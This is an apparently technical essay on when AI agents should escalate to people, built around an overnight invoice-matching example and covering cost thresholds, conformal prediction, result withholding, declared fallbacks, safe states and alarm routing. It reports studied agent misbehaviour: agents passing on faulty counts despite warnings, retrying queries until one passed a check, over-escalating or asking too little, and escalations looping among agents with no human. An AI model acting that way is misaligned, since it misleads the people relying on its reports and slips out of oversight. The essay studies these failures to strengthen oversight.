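For an invoice alarm, the rule depends on what will happen if nobody responds, when it will happen and whether anyone can reverse it. The harness can get much of this from the payment queue without calling the model. The model would supply only what the harness can't look up, such as whether two instructions really conflict, and would quote the text that supports its answer. It should also be able to return "unknown".

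Someone then has to decide how the rule treats "unknown". Assuming the worst every time would recreate the inflation that Feng and colleagues found, but assuming the best could let $60,000 leave the account. A sensible compromise is to assume the worst only when the possible loss is irreversible. Other alarms would get the normal grade for their type, with a list of what is missing.

The agent could still request a higher grade if it gives a reason, since it may notice something the rule doesn't cover. If it does this for half of its alarms, either the rule or the agent needs correcting. The person who closes each case can record the grade it deserved in hindsight, to help find out which. This takes a few seconds, and after a few months the company can see whether its critical alarms were critical. It should also check a sample of minor alarms, because a case graded too low may never have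 reached anyone who could object.

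## Deciding when to interrupt a person

A severity grade shows how quickly someone must respond to an alarm, but it is sometimes unclear whether to raise one at all. The agent then has to weigh the disruption of asking a person against the harm a mistake could cause.

### The cost rule

Suppose the company has two suppliers with the same name, and the agent must decide which one received a payment. Asking costs about $5 of an accountant's time, and finding and correcting a wrong match costs $50. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, going ahead without asking costs (1 − *p*) × $50 on average. That is $2.50 if *p* is 0.95, so the agent should go ahead, and $10 if *p* is 0.80, so it should ask.

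If *c* is the cost of asking and *w* is the cost of an error, asking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *w* is greater than *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

If asking a person costs $5 and an error costs $50, the agent should ask when *p*, the probability that it is right, is below 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes the average cost, provided the agent estimates *p* accurately. If an error costs $500, the threshold rises to 0.99. If an error costs less than the question, as with a two-cent rounding difference, the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask.

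Suppose the agent overestimates *p* by 0.15. When the true probability is 0.80, it estimates 0.95 and goes ahead. This loses $10 on average, while asking would have cost $5. The agent makes this mistake whenever the true probability is between 0.75 and 0.90, and it wastes up to $7.50 per case on average. An agent that underestimates *p* by 0.15 never estimates above 0.85, so it always asks, which wastes at most $5 per case.

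The accountant may also pick the wrong supplier. If this happens at rate *h*, asking costs *c* + *h* × *w* on average, and the threshold falls by *h* to 1 − *h* − *c*/*w*. A 5% error rate lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. *CAPTURE* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a question has a fixed cost and the answer may be wrong.

A single error rate is a simplification, since people probably make more mistakes on the hard cases that an agent passes to them. They may also accept the agent's recommendation, as some participants did in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. An accountant who always agrees with the agent is wrong as often as the agent, so asking costs $5 and prevents no errors.

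### Thresholds that models use by default

If a developer doesn't set a threshold, the model's own tendency to ask or go ahead acts as one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a guest had canceled a hotel booking, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. Each prompt included an accuracy figure for similar cases, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers compared cases with different figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

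This implicit threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't say how bad an error or a question would be. But 53% suits a task where an error is about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano's 91% suits one where it is about eleven times as bad. Both models come from OpenAI, and size didn't predict the threshold in the other families either. A company that switches models may therefore unintentionally change how often its agents ask.

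The researchers also removed the accuracy figure to measure the models' confidence. If a model then escalated as often as it had with a figure of 90%, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The gaps for individual conditions are approximate, because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the accuracy figure rose.

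### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%. The table shows how often the models made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
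| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs had little effect unless the model could also reason at length. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and most with both.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the prompt, worked out the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases in almost every test, including tests on movie preferences, a task it wasn't trained on.

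This perfect score relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly with it. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule, but not to judge how likely it was to be right. An invoice agent would have no accuracy figure unless the company kept records of how often each kind of match was correct.

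### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set the threshold, so it doesn't have to trust the model's stated confidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that receive ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

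1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
2. For calibration, people label the correct option in 400 example situations. The software records the probability that the model gave to each correct option.
3. The software sets a cutoff that enough of the correct options pass. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method ranks the 400 probabilities from high to low and uses the 341st. KnowNo makes the cutoff slightly more cautious, in case the 400 examples are unrepresentative by chance.
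4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that passes the cutoff. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the same procedure gives the invoice agent a cutoff of 0.30. If the agent assigns 0.80 to one supplier and 0.15 to the other, only the first passes, and the agent records the match. If it assigns 0.55 and 0.40, both pass, and it asks a person.

The method guarantees that the correct option passes the cutoff in at least 85% of new situations. If the person always picks the correct option when it is offered, the robot also chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, about 87% of plans were correct with both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. However, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

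Without help, the PaLM 2 robot chose correctly in only 62% of the kitchen trials, so its questions were useful, but it asked many. In a multi-step task of sorting food by a person's preferences, it needed help at least once in 92% of trials to meet a target of 75%.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the company takes on fifty new suppliers or the bank changes its payment descriptions, the old cutoff may let through far more errors, and the method will not detect this. The company would need to label new examples from time to time. Labeling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

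Even when the assumption holds, the 85% is an average over all cases. If the robot asks for help in two thirds of them, the permitted errors could all fall in the remaining third, where nearly half of its actions could then be wrong. The method also counts every error equally, so a company should calibrate separately for $50 mistakes and $60,000 mistakes. It also requires the model's input to describe the situation fully, and a feed with 150 missing payments does not meet that requirement.

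### The cost of an interruption

The $5 in the cost rule has several parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the cost of notifying a person, the cost of answering and the cost of delay. If the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question before anyone takes it up, the company pays for the notification but not for an answer.

How much a notification disrupts someone depends on what they are doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) estimates a computer user's activity from evidence such as their calendar, their typing and the sound in their office. It assigns each possible activity a cost of interruption, then averages these costs, weighted by how likely each activity is, to get the expected cost. The benefit of an alert is the loss it prevents by reaching the person before they would have checked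 anyway. An alert is worth sending if this benefit is greater than the expected cost.

Suppose waking an accountant at 02:14 costs $100. If the short feed only leaves 150 invoices on hold, calling immediately instead of at eight might save $20 by finishing the job sooner, so that question can wait until eight, when asking costs only $5. But the suspicious $60,000 payment has an expected loss of $3,000 if nobody cancels it by three, so calling about it immediately is worth about $2,900 more than it costs.

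Combining messages can make them worth sending. If an interruption costs $5 plus $1 per question, a question worth $3 isn't worth asking alone. Three such questions together are worth $9 and cost $8.

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) distinguishes the value of information from the value of an alert. Important information may not justify an alert if the person is busy with something more urgent. An alert can also be valuable when the person has already received the information, because they may have forgotten it by the time they make a decision that depends on it.

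Wilkins and colleagues built assistants that alert people in charge of army units and robot teams. The software used adjustable rules to sort alerts into three or four priority levels. It did not calculate exact values because, they argued, precise numbers from an inaccurate model create false confidence. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts to be unwanted. A rate this low is harder to achieve when few cases need a person, and it does not count any events the assistants missed.

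Their warning about precise numbers also applies to the cost rule, but rough figures are often good enough there. If an error costs $100 instead of the estimated $50, the threshold only moves from 0.90 to 0.95.

### Limits on the number of questions

A simple way to protect people's attention is to cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight models on simulated customer-service and shopping tasks. They measured attention cost by counting questions and adding a surcharge for any that were hard to read or avoidable, for example because the customer had already answered them. The table compares each cap with unlimited questions:

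| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column better shows the downside of a cap, because the agents could complete many tasks without asking anything. Merely telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%.

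The quality of the questions mattered as well as their number. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the judgments where they saw a difference. Avoidable questions explained nearly all of this, and the length of the questions had little effect. Some models gained much more from each question than others. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 reward points over not asking, whereas GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

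Zhang and colleagues then had the agents check each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers. This reduced the demand on the customer's attention by another 13% under the same cap, with little loss of reward. When the agents reviewed their questions without the record, they removed useful questions as well as useless ones.

A cap is risky because an agent with no questions left has to go ahead without an answer. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that company policy required, and an invoice agent would need a similar exemption for critical alarms. Even without a cap, agents can ask too little. In the shopping tasks, agents with unlimited questions learned only 31.1% of the customers' unstated requirements. HiL-Bench, another test of agents, therefore penalizes both missed escalations and needless questions.

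These customers were simulated and gave details only when asked. Real customers may explain more at the start, which would make questions less valuable.

### When to ask

An answer becomes less useful as the agent does more work based on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at a set point during the run. On one benchmark, this was the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

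| Share of the run completed when the information arrived | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never supplied | 0.40 | 0.33 |

When the goal is missing, the agent doesn't know what to produce and needs to ask almost immediately. When an input is missing, the agent doesn't know which data to use, but it can sometimes find the right data by exploring. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

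An agent that asks a question early can keep working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, having more of this work can make it better to ask sooner. The invoice agent could send its question about the feed and match the 250 payments while it waits.

The agent can also search for the answer, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point asking a person is better than searching again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's records contain the answer, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, which falls to about 17% after one failure, 10% after two, and about 6% after three.

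The decision becomes harder when several agents share one person, because each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always optimal. Their alternative estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the system knows how likely a search is to succeed, which a real company could only estimate.

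### How often agents ask in practice

Gulati and colleagues also ran three models for 100 sessions each on tasks with incomplete instructions and let them decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the run, respectively, which is too late for most questions about the goal. Newer models may behave differently.

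Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often as tasks get harder, and that these questions increase faster than users' interruptions do. On complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it.

Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic therefore argues against rules that require approval for every action. However, stepping in only when something looks wrong requires someone to be watching, so it doesn't work for unattended jobs, such as an invoice job running at 02:14.

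### Actions that nobody can undo

When a person can easily correct a mistake, an error does little harm and the agent can often proceed without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that generates possible user preferences, simulates the user's likely answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. When users could correct its answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no benefit. On household tasks where its actions were final, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many.

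Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and they asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. This fits the result for Qwen3.5-9B, which escalated less when it reasoned without being told the costs.

A mistake is cheap to correct only if someone notices it. A wrong match may cost $2 to fix in a draft that an accountant will review, but it could cost much more in accounts that nobody checks.

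For an irreversible action with a large possible loss, the cost rule sets a confidence threshold too high to verify in practice. If an error would lose $60,000 and a question costs $5, the threshold is 1 − 5/60,000, or about 0.99992. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets this threshold would take about 36,000 correct decisions in a row, while 400 would only show that its error rate is below about 0.75%. It is simpler to have the harness require approval for every such action, however confident the agent is.

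Asking a person before irreversible actions that risk a large loss may not require many interruptions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents using its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls in a night would make about eight such calls, and not all of them would risk a large loss. The estimate comes from a model that judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that several calls cause together.

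The agent can also reduce the possible loss instead of asking. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. His example is LookOut, a program that read email and helped users schedule meetings. Depending on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, it did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment without asking. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. Similarly, an invoice agent that isn't sure about a payment could prepare it as a draft for someone to release in the morning, provided the payment isn't due overnight.

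## What the agent does after raising an alarm

An alarm may go unanswered for hours, and the agent has to decide what to do with its unfinished work in the meantime. It can continue with a warning attached to the doubtful result, withhold that result, pause the work that depends on it, or stop everything. The stronger responses prevent more damage but delay more good work.

### Matching the response to the fault

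The right response depends on how severe the alarm is and how sure the harness is that the fault is real. For the invoice job, the rules might look like this:

| Alarm | Fault suspected | Fault proven |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Continue with a warning on the result | Withhold the result and continue with the rest |
| Major | Pause the work that depends on the result | Withhold the result and pause the work that depends on it |
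| Critical | Block irreversible steps and ask at once | Stop everything in a safe state |

What the agent does next also depends on whether it can fix the problem itself. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language for setting rules in software teams that include agents. When a checker issues a "warn", the agent may attempt a limited number of repairs. If it runs out of attempts, the "warn" becomes a "blocker". A "blocker" means that only a person can resolve the problem, for example because two requirements conflict. It stops the process even if every other checker approves.

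Enforced checks turn many silent failures into visible stalls. If an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 2% of tasks fail silently and 18% stall visibly. The checker will also stall some tasks the agent got right.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, suggest a longer scale of responses: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, escalate or terminate. The choice would depend on a confidence score based on evidence such as data quality. They haven't tested this.

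Blocking an action is simple only until the action takes effect, a point that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls the action commit. Before the commit, the harness can hold the action, reduce the agent's permissions or rewrite the request. Afterwards, it can only try to compensate. For example, if the payment software runs at six, the harness has to pause the payments before then or try to get refunds from 150 suppliers.

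### Warnings and enforced withholding

A warning to the agent is useful only if it changes what the agent reports. Dip and colleagues tested whether warnings do so with seven open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b. The agents answered 36 questions about how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the server misread the request in one of six ways, such as ignoring a condition, and returned a plausible count with a success status. Repeating the request produced the same count.

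Their harness, SilentGuard, detects such faults with a *count identity*. Suppose a company made 10 payments in June, 3 of them abroad. A working database returns 3 for June payments abroad, 7 for those not abroad and 10 for the total, and 3 + 7 = 10. A database that ignores the "abroad" condition returns 10 for all three queries, so the two parts add up to 20 instead of 10. The harness can then detect that the answer is unreliable without having the right one. It repeats the test for each condition, so a question with three conditions takes six extra queries.

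Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on a failed check:

| Response | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning to the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Enforced withholding | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

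The warning barely helped. In a test with an earlier version of the check, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound results to 0.43 after a warning, but they usually reported the number anyway. Only 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so most would have reached readers with no caveat. A harness should therefore add its warning to the final report instead of relying on the agent to mention it.

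Permission to abstain helped much more, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When withholding was enforced, the worst model gave wrong answers 3.7% of the time.

Blocking counts also failed when the decision to block rested on poor evidence. When a separate model judged the counts without access to the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were wrong, even though the harness blocked every count the model rejected. When the model had access to the queries, blocking reduced the error rate to 6.1%. Passing on its verdicts only as advice left the rate at 71.2%.

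The harness also has to hide any count that fails the check. One variant refused unverified answers but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that count. SilentGuard removes the failed count, rejects an unverified answer twice, and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

Without a guard, three newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs. A warning reduced the rate to 11.3% for Sol but left Terra at 53.9% and Luna at 63.2%. It also lowered their average accuracy on sound data from 92.1% to 71.8%. Withholding kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% for all three, and accuracy on sound data was 98.1%.

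Many checks are less certain than the count identity. For a check learned from past data, SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of sound results on which the check has held. It withholds a result only if this estimate is 1% or less, and otherwise it warns. A rule that the bank's nightly feed has at least 300 lines would need to hold on 98 sound nights before SilentGuard would withhold a result that broke it. None of the learned checks in the experiments had held on that many sound results.

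### The costs of withholding

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by not answering. Its share of correct answers under a fault fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, partly because one fault disrupted the harness's own check queries but often left the agent's count correct.

Withholding answers is worthwhile if errors are harmful enough. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *λ* points and an abstention scores zero. Withholding then beats having no guard when *λ* is above (16.4 − 2.4)/(74.0 − 1.7), or about 0.2. The penalty for a wrong payment total would easily exceed that.

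Automatic repair, in which the harness recalculated the count by another method, is a stronger alternative to withholding. It got 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong. Under the same scoring, withholding is better only if the penalty for an error is at least about 44 times the credit for a correct answer.

That advantage disappeared on six new kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finalizing the method. They ran the harness alone on 216 tasks. Automatic repair returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts, an error rate of 24.5%, compared with 61.1% with no guard. It also returned fewer correct answers, 19.0% compared with 38.9% with no guard.

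All 53 of those errors came from faults that kept the count identity true. For example, if a search for the supplier "Ash" also counts "Ashby", a search for every supplier except "Ash" leaves Ashby out, and the two counts still add up to the total. Queries to the same database can't expose an error that the database makes consistently. The invoice job has an independent source, because the list of 400 invoices doesn't come from the bank.

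An explicit error can be better than withholding, because the agent may be able to fix the request. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine public research databases. SilentGuard rejected requests that used an undocumented option, and many agents then corrected their requests. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. This supports Sethi and colleagues' suggestion that harnesses should make hidden failures explicit.

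SilentGuard also repeats a suspicious request once before it acts, in case the fault was temporary. When faults cleared after one call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks if every request was sent twice, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But sending every request twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, so a harness should limit automatic repeats to requests that only read data.

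### Declared fallbacks

When an agent withholds its usual output after raising an alarm, it can provide a weaker fallback instead. The agent should declare the fallback, stating what it substituted, what quality was lost and when the substitute expires.

If the invoice agent falls back on the company's payment instructions without declaring it, the report reads "400 invoices matched." A declared fallback would read:

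> 250 invoices matched to bank payments. The other 150 matched only to the company's payment instructions, because the bank feed was incomplete. These 150 matches don't confirm that any money left the account, and they expire at noon.

At noon, the harness puts the 150 invoices back on hold unless the bank has confirmed the payments. Without an expiry time, the provisional matches could still be in the accounts at the end of the year. Each of the 150 rows also needs its own label, since someone may copy the spreadsheet without the summary.

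Some systems already record failures in the results they return. *AutoManifold* (2026) describes agents that design ways to visualize data. If their design fails, the software uses a standard method and records in the result that it did so and why. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, returns partial results with a note of which subtasks failed.

A fallback can also end when the original method works again. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes an agent system for a solar telescope with four levels of operation, from full use of a remote language model down to manual observation. Three failed connection checks in a row trigger a switch to a lower level, and one successful call to the model restores full operation. The system logs each switch with its time, but observers who rely on the output would also need to see the current level.

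Silent fallbacks are acceptable when nobody would act differently if they knew about them. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a word game whose hints come from a small language model on the player's phone. If the model fails, the game shows generic hints instead, and the player may not notice and loses very little.

The model's own memory is a riskier substitute for a failed tool because it doesn't contain data such as last night's withdrawals from a company's bank account. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that when tools failed, agents did reasonably well on general-knowledge tasks but very badly on tasks that needed specialized data.

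### Work that can continue

While an agent waits for an answer, it can do any work whose result doesn't depend on that answer. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across servers and devices, lets an agent retrieve past records while it waits for confirmation, but the agent must get approval before taking an action that requires consent.

The invoice agent can therefore match the 250 payments, but it should not send payment reminders, calculate the total still owed or release new payments. If it did these things on a guess, someone might have to redo them all when a late answer arrived, and suppliers might already have acted on the reminders.

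Some dependencies are easy to miss. If one supplier sent two invoices for $600 and the incomplete feed shows only one $600 payment, the agent can't be sure which invoice that payment settles. The other payment may be among the missing lines, so both invoices should stay on hold even though one seems to have a match.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, having other work to do makes it better for an agent to ask sooner. A purchasing agent needs to know the latest acceptable delivery date. There is a 50% chance that old orders contain the date, one search would show whether they do, and the manager is available half the time. Under the example's assumptions, an agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent that still has to calculate prices should ask immediately. If the manager is available to answer, it does the calculation. If not, it searches the old orders and withdraws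 the question if it finds the date. Asking first raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the best policy overall for the agent with prices to calculate.

The harness should save the completed work before it sends the question, so that the answer refers to something that exists. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for long scientific projects that does this and also gives each set of choices its own identifier. If the options change, the system treats them as a new offer. In the invoice job, this would prevent a "yes" to smaller pages from approving a different plan the agent came up with an hour later. If the system can't accept an answer, the work stays paused.

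### When nobody answers

The simplest default is for the agent to keep waiting, as with the 150 invoices on hold, because a lack of reply isn't approval. The harness can notify more people as the deadline approaches, but it still needs a rule for what happens if nobody replies.

When waiting is expensive, the company can compare the expected cost of each default. For example, a 5% chance of fraud on the unfamiliar $60,000 payment makes the expected loss $3,000 if nobody cancels it by three. If it is a genuine tax payment, canceling it might lead to a $200 late fee, for an expected cost of 0.95 × $200 = $190. Canceling is the better default here because someone can resend a genuine payment in the morning.

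The company would have to authorize that cancellation in advance, and the agent should state in the alarm that it will happen at three. The default should never be to grant the permission the agent is asking for. If the agent asks whether it may pay a supplier and nobody replies, it must not pay.

In the *Five-Plane* design, an action can wait until a deadline for a condition to be met, such as the completion of a security check. If the condition isn't met in time, the system reassesses the action and often pauses it or escalates. An agent should stop spending money while it waits. *Research-Native by Construction* records whether anyone is attending to a paused job, so an unattended worker can shut down instead of waiting indefinitely.

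### Safe states

Stopping is safe only if the system can remain stopped without causing harm. NASA's design rules for flight software require a spacecraft in a safe state to keep its temperature and orientation stable, preserve vital resources, remain able to receive commands and not need immediate attention. One set of rules gives 14 days as a typical time this state should last, based on how often controllers contact the spacecraft.

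For the invoice agent, a safe state would mean that no doubtful payment is queued, the finished matches are saved and people can still reach the harness. It should last longer than one night, since an alarm raised on the Friday evening of a holiday weekend may go unanswered until Tuesday. NASA's rules also require fault detection to keep working in the safe state, because an operator's mistake may have caused the stop.

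A company should test its safe state before relying on it. NASA lost its Lewis spacecraft because the safe mode had a design flaw. The investigators also blamed the operators for relying on this unproven mode and for not monitoring the spacecraft adequately.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. *Nexus* warns that canceling the local wait for a remote action doesn't show that the action has stopped. If the harness halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay again. The harness should finish recording the payment before it stops, or check with the bank whether the payment went through before it restarts.

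### When stopping is dangerous

Some tasks have no safe place to stop. A surgical robot can't safely freeze in the middle of a cut, and a driverless car that stops in the road may block an ambulance. A system that halts at every fault may cause more harm than the faults would have.

NASA faced this problem with LADEE, a spacecraft that entered orbit around the Moon in October 2013. Cannon, Berg and colleagues explain in *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver* that the spacecraft had to fire its engine at a set time for the Moon's gravity to capture it. A five-minute delay would have meant losing some of the scientific work, and a delay of more than 20 minutes would have made the mission unviable. The normal safe mode would have turned the spacecraft away from the direction it needed for the burn.

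The team therefore disabled most of the automatic responses and set the fault detectors to "report only". If the computer restarted, it would prepare for the burn instead of entering safe mode. Controllers had five signals that showed whether the engine was firing. They would intervene only if at least four indicated a failure, because acting on a faulty sensor could have interrupted a good burn. The burn went as planned, so the team never needed the emergency procedures.

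This is a strong argument against a universal rule to stop, but it doesn't support letting an agent continue unsupervised. LADEE's team analyzed the likely faults in advance, wrote and rehearsed a response to each, and put extra staff on duty for the burn, whereas nobody is watching the invoice agent at 02:14. A company whose payroll run must not stop before the bank's deadline could adopt "report only" for that hour, but it would need someone on duty to read the reports.

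## Getting the case to a person who can resolve it

A safe state gives people time to respond, but the 150 invoices stay on hold until someone with the authority to decide receives the alarm, deals with it and gets an answer back to the agent. A case can get lost at any of these steps, often while the software that sent the alarm still shows success.

### Delivered, seen, accepted and resolved

An alarm counts as delivered when it reaches a device or queue the recipient uses, and as seen when the recipient opens it. It counts as accepted when a named person takes responsibility for it, and as resolved when that person has fixed the problem or made the decision.

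| Last stage reached | How the case gets lost | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The phone number is out of date, or the alarm system has crashed | A delivery receipt, and a heartbeat from the alarm system |
| Delivered | The email arrives at 02:15, when the recipient is asleep | A timer that moves on to the next person |
| Seen | Three people read it, and each assumes that another will handle it | A rule that one person must accept by name |
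| Accepted | The accountant who took the case goes into a meeting and forgets it | A second timer that runs until the case is resolved |
| Resolved | The accountant replies "go ahead" to an address that the harness doesn't read | A confirmation that the agent has resumed work |

A single "acknowledge" button makes these stages hard to tell apart, because some people press it to accept the case and others press it to stop the noise. Tango Controls' *Alarm System* (2016), written for software that runs scientific instruments, has separate commands for acknowledging an alarm and silencing it. Silencing stops only the sound, for a period set for that alarm. A finance team could have one button for "I'll take this" and another for "remind me in 20 minutes".

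### Choosing the recipient

The recipient needs both the knowledge and the authority to make the decision. Anyone on the finance team might be allowed to approve smaller pages for the bank feed, but the alarm about the suspicious $60,000 payment has to reach someone whose instructions the bank will accept. An IT operator on the night shift might see that alarm within seconds and be unable to act on it.

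*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises companies to name the person or role that owns each decision when they build the escalation path. If the owner can't stop, revise or narrow the agent's action, the company should grant that authority before holding them accountable. The alarm can also include whom to contact. The *Phoebus Alarm Server* from SLAC, an American accelerator laboratory, has a guidance field for this and for an explanation of the alarm.

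Office software offers several ways to choose who receives a case. UiPath's *Escalations* lists a fixed recipient, the group member with the fewest pending tasks, each member in turn, a whole group, any of whom can claim the task, and a recipient chosen by the model. A fixed recipient may be on vacation, and a group may leave the task unclaimed. If the model can't identify a valid recipient, the software creates the task without one. This avoids sending bank details to the wrong person, but nobody owns the case, so it needs a timer more than any other case does.

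*A2H* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the agent searches a register of people by skill and availability. In its example, an agent traces a crash to a server configuration and finds Bob, an available engineer, and his preferred channel for urgent messages. The agent asks him which of two files to change, and he answers with one click. For payments, the register would also have to record what each person may approve.

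### When the recipient is another agent

An escalation can also go to another agent, which can be sensible because that agent may have access to data the first one lacks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* allows the second agent to reply with a further escalation. But the chain of escalations has to end with a person, and companies can break it without noticing.

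Pan's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes how an escalation meant for a person can go to another agent instead. An agent's tool for escalating to a human opened a support ticket. The support team had put a triage agent on the ticket queue to cope with the volume, and it passed difficult tickets to a specialist agent. When the specialist was unsure, it used the escalation tool, which opened another ticket. Six months later, an audit found that no person had touched any of the escalations it sampled.

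Pan's account is a blog post that names no company, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. But the mechanism is plausible. Each team made a reasonable change to its own system, and the first agent got the same reply, "ticket created", whether a person, a program or nobody read the ticket. A count of tickets created would have shown 100% success throughout. Pan suggests measuring the share of escalations with at least one logged human action before they close.

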